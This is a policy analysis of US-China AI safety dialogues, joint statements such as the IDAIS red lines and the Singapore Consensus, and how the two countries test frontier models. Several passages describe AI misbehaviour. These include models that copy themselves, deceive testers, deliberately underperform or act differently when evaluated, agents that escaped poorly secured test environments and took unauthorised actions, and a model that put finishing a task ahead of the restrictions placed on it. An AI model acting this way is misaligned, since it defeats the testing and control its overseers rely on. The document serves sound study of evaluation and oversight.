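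The grades rest on the researchers' judgement. Two authors graded each case of overlap separately and settled disagreements by discussion, but the team did not calculate a formal measure of agreement between coders. Such a measure matters because some agreement happens by chance. The team's summary contains four strong grades, ten moderate and six weak. Two people assigning grades at random in those proportions would agree 38% of the time (0.2² + 0.5² + 0.3²), so readers would need to know how far above 38% the two authors' agreement was before they discussed the cases.

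The study also covered twice as many Chinese documents as American ones, though the number of labelled passages was closer, at 241 to 189. About 85% of the American passages came from the executive branch, while companies supplied 48% of the Chinese passages and only 12% of the American ones. Much of the study therefore compares the American government with Chinese companies. A large part of the American material came from Biden's order, which Donald Trump rescinded in January 2025. The results describe what organisations in the two countries wrote in early 2024, which may differ from what they tested at the time.

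### Forbidden content and dangerous help

Siddiqui and colleagues found that Chinese and American evaluations differed mainly in purpose. Chinese evaluations focused more on politically sensitive content, and American ones on capabilities that matter for national security.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, included hazardous chemicals among more than 20 items in its safety benchmark. It grouped them with gambling and pornography under "content security". Biden's order focused more on how much AI would add to the help the internet already gave someone who wanted to make a weapon.

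These concerns lead to different tests. A content test checks whether the model's answers contain anything forbidden. A capability test compares what people can do with and without the model, as in the hypothetical biology trial with 40 volunteers described earlier. A model that refuses every question naming a banned substance would pass the content test, but it might still help a skilled user through a series of individually harmless steps. Another model might fail the content test by repeating a paragraph from a school textbook, even though the paragraph wouldn't help anyone build anything.

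Siddiqui and colleagues recommended a different forum for each kind of subject:

- The two governments would discuss tests of national-security capabilities, including which fields to test and where to set red lines, and how to keep advanced AI away from non-state groups.
- Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization would take reliability, robustness and adversarial testing, but only for the safety of commercial products.
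- Industry groups that label AI-generated content would bring in Chinese companies.
- Legal experts in Track 2 talks would compare registration systems and thresholds based on computing power, while scientists in series such as IDAIS would discuss how AI can help make AI safer, for example by automating evaluations.

This division keeps the most sensitive tests out of private hands, which is consistent with the leak analyses. It was a little impractical in 2025, when officials had met only once for AI talks, but the dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed to in May 2026 could take up the first recommendation. One of the recommendations concerns IDAIS, which Siddiqui's employer hosts. The team also warns that dialogue is not necessarily most valuable where the two sides have common ground. Delegates may have the least to teach each other about reliability, where they already agree.

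### The Shanghai framework and its tests

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a leading research institute, and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which gives developers a procedure for identifying severe risks, testing for them and responding to the results. The laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies the procedure to recent models. It covers seven areas, most of which would be familiar to an American tester: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, AI research that escapes human control, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems.

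The analysis starts from the environment in which a model operates, the source of the threat, and the capability that would make the harm possible. For example, a model might have access to a company's network, a user might want to extort money, and the model might be good at finding software flaws. Removing any one of these makes the attack less likely. A content test covers much less of this because it checks only the text the model produces.

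Results fall into green, yellow and red zones. The yellow line is an early-warning threshold. No model crossed a red line, and none reached the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most were also green for self-replication and strategic deception, but some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were yellow. The reliability of a green result depends on how well testers drew out the model's capabilities, and the models tested are now more than a year old.

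The laboratory has since made the tests harder. Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), released in February, adds 17 difficult scenarios for autonomous cyberattacks and an exercise that combines attack and defence to patch vulnerabilities automatically. According to the project page of AI45Lab, the team behind the framework, the deception tests include checks for whether a model is dishonest under pressure and whether it deliberately scores low to hide an ability. In early 2024, Siddiqui and colleagues had found only some Chinese concern about self-replication and evasion of oversight, but within little more than a year a major Chinese laboratory was testing for both.

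CAICT, which is closer to the regulators, has been less consistent in what it tests. Jeffrey Ding, one of Siddiqui's co-authors, tracks its benchmark in his newsletter *ChinAI*. In *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, Ding notes that the benchmark once covered subjects such as "appeal for power", but that the update for early 2025 reported only on hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact). In November 2025 CAICT ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority but also found that most coding models lacked safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, according to *AI Safety in China #24*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter. CAICT widened its benchmark to include frontier risks in February 2026, according to *AI Safety in China #26*.

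Chinese organisations have mostly kept their content tests and added dangerous-capability tests to them. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led benchmark aimed at problems such as data leaks and hallucinations. The *Digital Rights Report July 2026* from the group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) cites research showing that political requirements have become more deeply embedded in Chinese technical standards for generative AI.

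This is partly why China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) objects to talk of a "consensus" between developers in the two countries. The project, which studies Chinese media and political language, supports dialogue on catastrophic risks. But it argues that the Communist Party's political goals constrain Chinese companies and scientists, and that parts of the state's idea of AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. A Chinese self-replication test is still just as useful to an American tester. The objection matters more if the two sides try to agree on an overall safety score, because a model could gain points for censorship.

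### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

Concordia AI also has a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which runs the same tests on models from several countries. The first version covered 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and assessed cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. Concordia AI says in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* that developers' own assessments lack common standards and independent checks, and that occasional outside tests do not track changes over time.

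Concordia AI launched version 2.0 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 19 July 2026. Nathan Labenz, an American podcaster who attended, describes it in Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*. Version 2.0 covers 47 models and adds manipulation as a fifth field. Each model gets a capability score, for what it could do, and a safety score, for how well it resists doing harm. Concordia AI plots the two scores against each other on a chart, with a diagonal line showing where they are equal. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argued in a 2024 speech that capability and safety should rise together along such a "45-degree line".

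Models available only through their developers' services, most of them American, were on or slightly above the line. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and most of which are Chinese, tended to be below it. Labenz also points to jailbreak tests (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards) by the American group FAR.AI, which had similar results. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were the hardest to break, Google's and xAI's were easier, and Chinese models were easier still. He thinks that without OpenAI and Anthropic, much of the gap between the two countries would disappear.

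A model can fall below the line while becoming safer. Suppose one version scores 40 for capability and 45 for safety, and the next scores 70 and 60. Safety has improved, but capability has risen twice as much. Something like this may be happening across the industry. In May 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold, though the rise in the indices could partly reflect new tests in version 2.0.

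The diagonal line is less exact than it looks because capability and safety have no common unit. If Concordia AI had scaled the safety tests so that a 60 became a 75, the second model in the example would be above the line. A model's rank within a field is therefore more informative than its distance from the line.

Where possible, Concordia AI tests models through the developer's own service, with the developer's filters in place. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without those filters, so the scores may understate the risk from malicious users. Labenz found that many Chinese experts are less concerned about this risk. Their regulators supervise services rather than models, and the largest models need hardware that few individuals own. That approach makes sense for protecting ordinary users, but not for stopping a well-funded criminal group or a foreign government. American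 and Chinese testers could therefore disagree about whether to test with the filters on, even if they agreed on all the test questions.

### How much Chinese developers publish

Concordia AI's 2026 *State of AI Safety in China* reviewed ten major Chinese companies. Labenz reports that five of them had recently published a safety evaluation with a model, though not with every release.

The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only 31 had a published safety result that could be matched to the model, and only nine of those results were available by launch. None of the companies had released a frontier text model with public dangerous-capability tests covering all three of cyberattacks, biology and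 loss of control.

The two figures are compatible because one counts companies and the other counts releases. A company that published an evaluation for one of its 100 models would count as a publisher in Concordia AI's figure but have a rate of 1% by SemiAnalysis's method. The lower figure also goes back to 2021, before safety reports were common anywhere. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, so its 3.6% cannot measure a gap between the countries. Leading American companies have published safety reports for some of their major models, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave failing grades to one American, one Chinese and one European company.

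*If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, an October 2026 analysis by Colville, finds that many Chinese laboratories withhold details of their internal safety tests. Their technical papers describe agents exploiting network access and sometimes crashing internal systems, but none reports an agent breaking out of a properly secured test environment. Z.AI kept a public list of software vulnerabilities that one of its models had found, then took it down and said it would publish future findings through state databases. CAICT's tests do not supply the missing details because it anonymizes most of its results, according to ChinAI.

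Public promises have done little to change this. By early 2025, 17 Chinese companies had endorsed domestic AI safety commitments, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. Some Chinese companies had also signed the 2024 Seoul AI summit commitments, which called for developers to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Labenz says the Chinese signatories never did so, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such policies, none of them Chinese. Labenz guesses that Chinese companies regard setting standards as the government's job and feel that publishing their own would be presumptuous.

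Z.AI, which signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu, worked with Concordia AI on a framework for open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists three Z.AI staff among its contributors. Private assessors have also begun to publish. According to Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, the safety company Fangcun AI found that DeepSeek's version 4.1 was much safer than earlier DeepSeek models but sometimes prioritized finishing a task over following the restrictions on it. Fangcun has a commercial interest in demand for such assessments.

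Because Chinese companies publish few test results, their employees may know a great deal about tests that outsiders have never seen, and a dialogue could teach foreign experts more than the published documents do. But the employees also have less public information that they can safely discuss.

### Whether dialogue caused the convergence

The timing is consistent with some influence from the dialogues. By spring 2024, IDAIS had met twice, and its participants had named autonomous replication and deception of regulators among their red lines. The Shanghai AI Laboratory was testing for self-replication and strategic deception by July 2025. The people involved also overlap. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) report in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that China's counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes, launched in February 2025, gave a formal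 platform to experts who already had strong international connections.

However, Chinese researchers could have learned nearly all of this by reading. Western groups published work on self-replication and deception, and a Tencent white paper examined by Siddiqui and colleagues already cited American model evaluations. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, by Elmgren, Singer and Guest, reports that the Shanghai AI Laboratory used Inspect for its own evaluations. Inspect is testing software from the UK AI Security Institute that anyone can download.

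Labenz saw the same pattern in July 2026 at the launch of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua University. The presenters' slides showed the logos of METR, the UK institute and other Western groups whose earlier work had inspired them. He also heard that a large Chinese technology company uses an AI agent to produce a daily report on American discussions of AI safety. The number of Chinese papers on AI safety had risen from a couple a month in 2023 to 50 or 60 a month, and many closely resembled Western ones.

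Another explanation is that Chinese models have become stronger. A developer gains little from testing whether a model can copy itself to another server if the model can barely write a working program. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that brought China much closer to the American frontier. Singer and colleagues observe that China has talked more concretely about catastrophic risks since then. CNAS counted at least seven powerful Chinese developers in June 2026, and their stronger models give them more reason to test for abilities such as self-copying.

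But increased capability explains only part of the sequence. Concordia AI found that Chinese researchers were working on tests for power-seeking and for chemical and biological misuse by spring 2024, before R1 was released. CAICT's benchmark update in May 2025, several months after R1, dealt only with hallucination. Stronger models probably made the tests seem more urgent, but researchers had already started working on them for some other reason.

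Domestic regulation has a clearer effect on companies. Labenz says Chinese companies deal with the Cyberspace Administration of China every week and sometimes every day. Companies naturally run the tests their regulator asks about, and until recently this favoured tests of content. SemiAnalysis notes that China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, not the capabilities of models, and a Chinese scholar quoted by ChinAI says the rules do not require regular red teaming. Regulation therefore better explains why the older Chinese tests survive than why new ones have appeared. That may be changing, since TC260's latest framework names loss-of-control risks, though it does not impose mandatory duties tied to capability.

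Published research is the best-supported explanation for the content of the new tests, because the borrowed software and citations are visible. A supporting role for dialogue is much harder to rule out. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, traces how concern about extreme risks spread in China from elite scientists to senior policymakers. Some of those scientists read the Western papers and also met Western colleagues. A conversation may have persuaded them to take a paper seriously, even though the footnotes would list only the paper.

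The case for dialogue would be much stronger with evidence that participants had shared a detail at a meeting before it was published, or that American developers had adopted a test they first heard about from Chinese colleagues. Labenz describes information moving almost entirely from west to east, which is what one would expect if Chinese researchers were learning mainly from published work.

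## What the published joint statements say about testing

Joint statements are the most public product of these dialogues. They show which tests scientists and former officials from rival countries will ask for under their own names, though they rarely show whether one delegate taught another a testing method. The requests became more detailed between 2023 and 2026, but the signatories still have not agreed on a test score that would require a developer to act.

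### Five IDAIS statements

IDAIS, the series led by computer scientists, first met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, on 18–20 October 2023, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), a survey by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Its conveners were Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, and Ya-Qin Zhang, also of Tsinghua and a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Nineteen people signed the meeting's statement, which came out on 31 October, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit.

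The Oxford statement (IDAIS, 2023) asked governments to register every model above "a certain capability threshold" and to require independent audits of developers' security and their models' safety. Developers would also have to tell the authorities how they expected a system to behave in outside evaluations. This would test the developer as well as the model, because a company that predicts its model will solve 10% of a set of hacking tasks does not understand its own system very well if outside testers get 40%. The Beijing, Venice and London statements do not repeat the prediction requirement. The Oxford statement also called for red lines that would trigger the immediate shutdown of a system and all its copies, but did not specify them.

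They proposed five lines in Beijing on 10–11 March 2024. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which 24 people signed, no AI system should:

- be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence;
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
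- be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines.

The last line matters to the others because test results mean little if a model can reliably fool its testers. Most of the lines depend on a word with no scale, such as "unduly", "substantially", "serious" or "consistently". The weapons line also needs a baseline of what the same person could do without the model.

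The Beijing signatories wanted testing methods to be ready before models came close to crossing these lines. They also wanted investment in red teaming and in automated evaluations under human oversight. Developers would carry the burden of proof, which they could meet with experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. A proof is stronger than an experiment because it covers every situation that fits its assumptions, not only those that somebody thought to test.

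The Venice meeting of 5–8 September 2024 produced the most detailed procedure. Its statement grew out of sessions on early-warning thresholds and verification, according to the organisers' press release, IDAIS's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024). In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), 31 signatories proposed two levels of scrutiny. A model below the early-warning thresholds would need only limited testing. For a model above them, the developer would have to write a safety case, meaning a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community the design is safe. Governments could also require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or released it.

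This scheme has a weak point, because the limited tests determine which models get the thorough ones. If the threshold is 40% and a model that could reach 45% reaches only 25% in the limited tests, nobody asks its developer for a safety case.

The Venice signatories also wanted outside auditors to have enough access to a developer's staff, systems and records to check its claims. They acknowledged that testing gives only a coarse picture of a model, so they wanted monitoring to continue after release, possibly with automatic checks that shut a model down if somebody runs it in conditions its safety case does not cover. They also asked states to recognise each other's national frameworks and to make those frameworks commensurable, so that results from one could be compared with results from another.

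Thirty-two people signed the next statement at a meeting in Shanghai on 22–25 July 2025 about AI systems that deceive people. According to the organisers' summary, IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the participants called for mandatory safety evaluations, red teaming, and monitoring before and after release. They also proposed "Global Verifiable Red Lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and verification.

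Concordia AI, whose chief executive, Brian Tse, was one of the signatories, notes in its *Special Edition* (2025) that much of this repeated earlier statements. The main change was the signatories' claim that some existing systems already had the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. If they are right, deception is already a problem for testers.

The Safe AI Forum and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hosted the fifth meeting at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names all four founders among the signatories. Tsinghua AIR, the institute Zhang founded, published the declaration's full text in English and Chinese in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

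The London signatories focused on cyberattacks and biological misuse. They expected people with minimal capacity to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They therefore said governments and developers should agree on capability thresholds that trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. The signatories wanted a "legal compact" for this because they did not think voluntary commitments were enough. They considered delay particularly important for open-weight models, since a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

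For biology, the signatories wanted tests of how much a model helps both experts and non-experts. The results can differ widely. Clear instructions for a routine laboratory technique may help a beginner a lot and an expert not at all, while help with designing a new pathogen may be useful only to someone who could build it. They also proposed oversight levels modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Authorities would get early access to the most worrying models, so that developers would not make the important judgements alone.

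| Meeting | Who would test or check | What would trigger action | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Independent auditors, with developers reporting to regulators | A capability threshold for registration and red lines for shutdown | The threshold and the lines |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Developers, who carry the burden of proof | Five red lines | How to measure words such as "substantially" |
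| Venice, September 2024 | Developers and independent auditors, plus independent experts for the most capable models | Early-warning thresholds | Where to set the thresholds, and who counts as independent |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Developers, with an international body coordinating verification | "Global Verifiable Red Lines" | How to verify the lines across borders |
| London, April 2026 | Developers and national authorities | Jointly agreed thresholds, mainly for cyberattack capability | The level of the thresholds, and what happens if developers and governments disagree |

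The London statement is the most specific about which dangers to test for, but it calls for less cooperation between countries on testing than the Venice statement did. It calls on the leading AI countries to develop "domestic capacity" to evaluate models. The signatories also wanted countries to share information about cyber threats and coordinate screening of synthetic DNA orders, but they mentioned sharing best practices only between companies, and for safeguards rather than tests. This approach is close to the "AI safety in parallel" that Sheehan proposed the same year. It also fits the leak analyses, which rate tests for cyber and biological weapons among the riskiest to share, although the signatories do not give that reason.

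### What a test for self-replication would have to settle

Two competent teams could build very different tests for self-copying from the Beijing wording, even though this line looks like the easiest of the five to test, since a model either makes a copy or does not.

Testers would have to agree on what counts as a copy. The line covers exact copies and also new systems of "similar or greater abilities". Testers can recognise an exact copy by comparing the two models' parameter files, but for a new system they need a measure of similarity. If a model trains a smaller one that scores 80% as well on most tasks, one team may count that as a copy and the other may not.

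The Beijing text requires both human "approval and assistance". Read literally, it therefore forbids some copying that a human has ordered. If an engineer tells an AI agent to install a second copy of itself on another of the company's servers and it does so unaided, the agent has crossed the line, because a human approved the copy but did not assist. The engineer would probably call this routine maintenance.

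The teams must also decide whether to test ability or tendency. The signatories wrote "able to", which suggests telling the model to copy itself and seeing whether it can. A team that worries about models acting on their own would instead create a situation where copying is possible and useful but nobody has asked for it. A model could easily copy itself in the first test but not in the second.

The result also depends on what the model is given at the start. A developer normally keeps a commercial model's parameters on protected servers. If the testers give the model a copy of its parameters, they skip what may be the hardest step, but if they do not, the test partly measures how well the developer protects its servers. The testers also have to decide whether to give the model money, online accounts or an internet connection.

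Testers could score the task in stages, such as obtaining the file, finding a computer, starting the copy and keeping it running. A model that succeeds at each stage half the time, independently, completes all four in about 6% of attempts (0.5⁴). Success at single stages could serve as the early-warning threshold and success at the whole chain as the red line. But a rule that no system should be able to do something implies a success rate of zero, which no number of failed attempts can prove, so somebody has to decide how small a risk is acceptable. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate could still be as high as 14% after 20 attempts without a success, and as high as 1% after 300.

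Even a long series of failures on a self-copying test may be misleading. According to the International AI Safety Report (2026), which Bengio chairs, some models can tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) recounts that the report also warns of an "evaluation gap", because benchmark results alone do not reliably predict real-world risk. A model may therefore hold back during the test, or it may fail only because the practice network is unlike a real one.

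More realistic tests, however, are more dangerous to run. Dong (2026), in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, cites 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents that Britain's AI Security Institute reported from controlled cyber evaluations. They caused no known harm. In other recent incidents, models escaped badly secured test environments and compromised outside systems, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). The researchers, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, wrote an open letter asking for common containment standards. Two countries comparing self-copying tests would need such standards as much as common scoring rules.

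The Shanghai AI Laboratory has already answered most of these questions for its own self-replication tests, in which some reasoning models reached the yellow zone. Another laboratory could answer them differently and still follow the wording of the Beijing statement.

IDAIS participants know that the red lines need more work. Zhang, who signed the Beijing statement, called in 2025 for continued investment in research to define them, according to ITU. Other groups have also struggled to define red lines. The World Economic Forum (2025) lists three criteria for a workable red line but concedes that some of its proposals, including one on advice about weapons of mass destruction, do not fully meet them. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people called for an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’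 on AI* notes that they did not specify the lines, although many of them had also signed the Beijing list.

### Comparable tests and the word 安全

If two laboratories can turn the same red line into different tests, they need a way to compare the results. Participants in the U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy discussed this problem in Beijing on 28–31 October 2025. In the agreement published by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, both sides said that interoperable evaluation methods, rather than uniform standards, could be a realistic near-term goal. They recommended that the two governments start talks on AI safety and security focused on interoperable evaluation and testing, and saw some urgency in agreeing on a framework. This recommendation on testing methods is more direct than any in the Beijing, Venice or London statements.

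Interoperability lets each side keep its questions secret, an advantage that the agreement does not spell out. In a hypothetical example, each country runs its own set of cyber tasks on the same three open-weight models. The models score 20%, 40% and 60% on the American tasks, and 35%, 50% and 65% on the Chinese tasks. A score of 50% on the Chinese tasks then corresponds to 40% on the American tasks. Anyone can download the three models, so the scores reveal little about either country's best systems.

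The conversion would be least reliable for models much stronger than the three in the comparison, because nobody knows whether the same pattern holds for stronger models. Those are also the models for which governments most need it. The conversion would also become inaccurate if only one side got better at elicitation, because the same model would then score higher in that side's country than before.

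The participants also recommended that leading laboratories and AI safety experts hold a high-level dialogue on loss of control, free from pressures between the two governments. They suggested inviting countries such as Britain, Canada and Singapore to discussions of extreme risks.

The two sides need to know they are discussing the same kind of test before they compare scores. The participants recorded that they use the word "safety" differently, and that the Chinese 安全 (*anquan*) also covers security. Neither English word therefore matches it. English-speaking engineers often use "safety" for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against attackers. According to the agreement, however, Americans mostly use "AI security" to mean weapons of mass destruction, cyber operations and loss of control, and loss of control could easily begin as an accident.

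Translators sometimes render 安全 as both "safety" and "security". Concordia AI, for example, gives the English name of a set of Chinese industry promises as the "China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework". Using both words avoids choosing the wrong one, but a foreign tester still can't tell from the name what the companies check. A Chinese expert who offers to compare 安全 tests could mean tests for forbidden content, tests of whether attackers can steal a model's data, or tests of whether the model would help someone build a weapon. There is less risk of confusion if the testers name the harm and the person who might cause it, and leave both English words out of the title.

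The London declaration names the harms, but its English and Chinese versions differ slightly. The English text warns about non-state actors "with minimal capacity", while the official Chinese translation describes them as having extremely limited resources. Testers using the English version might recruit beginners for an experiment, while those using the Chinese might recruit skilled people with little money.

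The definitions of a non-state actor also differ. The English footnote refers to non-governmental people and groups with the intent and capacity to misuse AI, while the Chinese one refers to actors without government authorisation and does not mention capacity. In the final appeal, "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake in the English version, but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the Chinese. These differences don't suggest that the signatories disagreed, but if translators can miss a factor of ten in a text for publication, delegates will probably miss subtler differences in a spoken discussion of test methods.

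### The Singapore Consensus

The two editions of the Singapore Consensus cover what researchers still need to learn about testing. The first, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, appeared on 8 May 2025 after a scientific conference in Singapore. The organisers sent participants a draft, collected written and in-person comments, and revised it to record points of broad agreement. The Decoder reports that more than 100 experts from eleven countries took part. The editors included Bengio, Russell and Max Tegmark of MIT, all of whom had signed IDAIS statements. Singapore's government supported the project, so it was less independent of government than IDAIS.

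One priority was to make assessments of AI models more valid and precise, according to Euronews (2025). A test is valid if it measures what the testers want to know, and precise if repeated measurements give nearly the same answer. Researchers often have to trade some of one for more of the other, because a break-in exercise is more realistic than a set of quiz questions but harder to repeat. Another was finding ways to test for dangerous behaviour, including AI operating outside human control.

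The drafters also explained why competitors might cooperate. According to The Decoder, they gave the example of companies jointly setting a threshold for help with cyberattacks. Tests showing that a system had crossed it would trigger countermeasures. Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua who has signed IDAIS statements, made a similar point about governments, telling Euronews that rivals do not want nuclear accidents in each other's countries.

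Both editions also cover secure evaluation infrastructure, which would let outsiders test a model without either side revealing its secrets. The developer might load the model onto a protected computer and the testers might load their questions. Neither could copy the other's material, and the computer would return only the scores. This would help with some of the problems in the leak analyses, including stolen test questions. But both sides would have to trust the computer, and the scores would still reveal how capable the model is. Red teaming would be harder to run this way because a red team has to read a model's answers to improve its next attack, and those answers may contain the information the developer wants to protect.

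Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the second edition, came out in July 2026 after a meeting in May. It reorganises the chapter on risk assessment from seven topics into five. Benchmarks, metrology (the science of measurement), and dangerous capabilities and propensities no longer have their own headings, and a new topic called "System Evaluations" seems to absorb them.

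The chapter grew from about six pages to ten. Coverage of secure evaluation infrastructure grew from part of one page to about two, which is some evidence that the drafters now give it more weight. The second edition also groups its research priorities by policy area near the front, presumably for officials who will not read the technical chapters. It is still a list of research to be done, and two laboratories could not use it to run the same test.

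Researchers who advise other regions may need different work first. *Strengthening global AI safety*, a commentary from a Southeast Asian perspective, argues that research should take regional needs into account and that Southeast Asian countries also need to align on governance questions the Consensus does not cover.

### How much the signatures prove

A joint statement leaves out anything that a signatory refused to accept or wanted to keep secret, even if the participants discussed it at length. The Shanghai signatories included Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun. Each could probably have told the other a lot about testing large models, but their signatures do not show whether they did.

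The signatories are also a fairly close group. Of the 32 people who signed in Shanghai, 21 had signed at least one earlier IDAIS statement. Six people signed all of the first four statements, including Fynn Heide, who runs the Safe AI Forum, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI. Scientists who take part in a series on extreme risks will tend to believe in those risks, so their agreement about them is weak evidence that experts in general agree.

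Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the October 2026 letter on containment. He argues that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than existential risks. Someone with that view could still want better test environments, so people who disagree about how bad things could get may still be able to agree about how to test. The IDAIS statements are not evidence of this because they combine testing and the severity of the risks.

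In consultations before one of the AI governance meetings of summer 2026, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others put safety first, according to Brookings. Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26* criticizes what it describes as a Chinese strategy of seeking consensus on AI safety abroad while demanding the state's own methods at home. If so, a Chinese scientist's signature on a joint statement would be a poor guide to what Chinese companies have to test.

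The organisers can reasonably answer the charge of like-mindedness by pointing to the Shanghai signatories, who included two officials of CAICT, the government think tank that runs one of China's main safety benchmarks, and others who have held posts in standards bodies. However, no signatory of the first four statements lists a job at OpenAI or Google, which run some of the world's most extensive testing programmes. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the series to the Pugwash conferences, which brought scientists from rival countries together during the Cold War and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. The comparison is partly self-praise, because Noema's publisher, the Berggruen Institute, co-hosted the Venice meeting.

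The digital economy agreement is better evidence that interest in comparable tests extends beyond this circle. None of its eight American delegates had signed an IDAIS statement. They came from finance, insurance, policy research and a technology trade association, and their leader, Dennis Blair, is a former US director of national intelligence. The Chinese delegates had closer ties to the circle. Xiao Qian, for example, is a vice dean of the Tsinghua institute that Xue directs.

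The complaint that the statements are too general is harder to answer, but greater detail can make full agreement harder to reach. After the Athens Roundtable of December 2025, the organisers published specific red lines on seven subjects in The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026). They explained that these had notable support but not full consensus. IDAIS asks its participants to sign the whole text, so they commit to it more firmly, but its wording is vaguer.

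Professional testers also publish vague statements. Members of a network of government AI institutes met in San Diego in 2025 to build agreement on good evaluation practice. According to UK AISI, one of their published points of consensus was that evaluations need clear objectives. Vague wording in a joint statement is therefore weak evidence that the participants had nothing more detailed to discuss.

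The delegates who reached the agreement that deals most directly with testing methods included no Americans who worked for an AI developer or a testing organisation. They seem to have noticed this gap, since they recommended bringing AI companies into the dialogues and adding technical experts to government delegations.

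## What participants report from the closed meetings

People who attended closed US-China meetings describe arguments that do not appear in any joint statement. One group spent nearly two years on how armed forces should test AI. Another has compared definitions and worked through hypothetical crises since 2019, but seems to have spent much less time on testing. Nearly all the participants who have described the meetings help run these dialogues or work for the institutions that host them, so their accounts of disagreements and slow progress are more convincing than their praise.

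### How a military dialogue arrived at test guidelines

In May 2024 DefenseScoop interviewed two Americans who were about to leave for a session in Thailand. One was Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. The other, a former senior official, spoke anonymously. They asked the outlet to hold the story until the session ended.

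The series began discussing AI in about 2018. When Shanahan joined around 2020, the participants were working on shared definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. For a while they misunderstood each other because the Chinese participants defined a lethal autonomous weapons system differently. Shanahan says they understood the difference only after both sides had published their definitions. Ordinary words also caused confusion, since the Chinese might use a word that translates as "platform" where the Americans said "system". If an American asks whether a system passed its tests, a Chinese expert might therefore say yes because the drone flew well, even if nobody had checked its targeting software.

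The anonymous official says the Chinese wanted to settle broad principles first, and the Americans used case studies and role-play to move them on to practice. One exercise involved two countries called Green-Land and Blue-Land. A weapon belonging to one hits the other's plane and kills the pilot, and the weapon's owner has to show that an algorithm went wrong and that it did not mean to attack. Participants quickly saw that nobody would believe this in a relationship as tense as the US-China one. The claim would be credible only if the government had worked hard on safety standards and transparency beforehand. For example, test records from before the accident showing that the weapon sometimes misidentified aircraft would be some evidence of a malfunction, and much better evidence than records that appeared only afterwards.

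According to the American official, the exercise was an eye-opener for the Chinese, who realised they would have to discuss details. DefenseScoop does not quote any Chinese participants.

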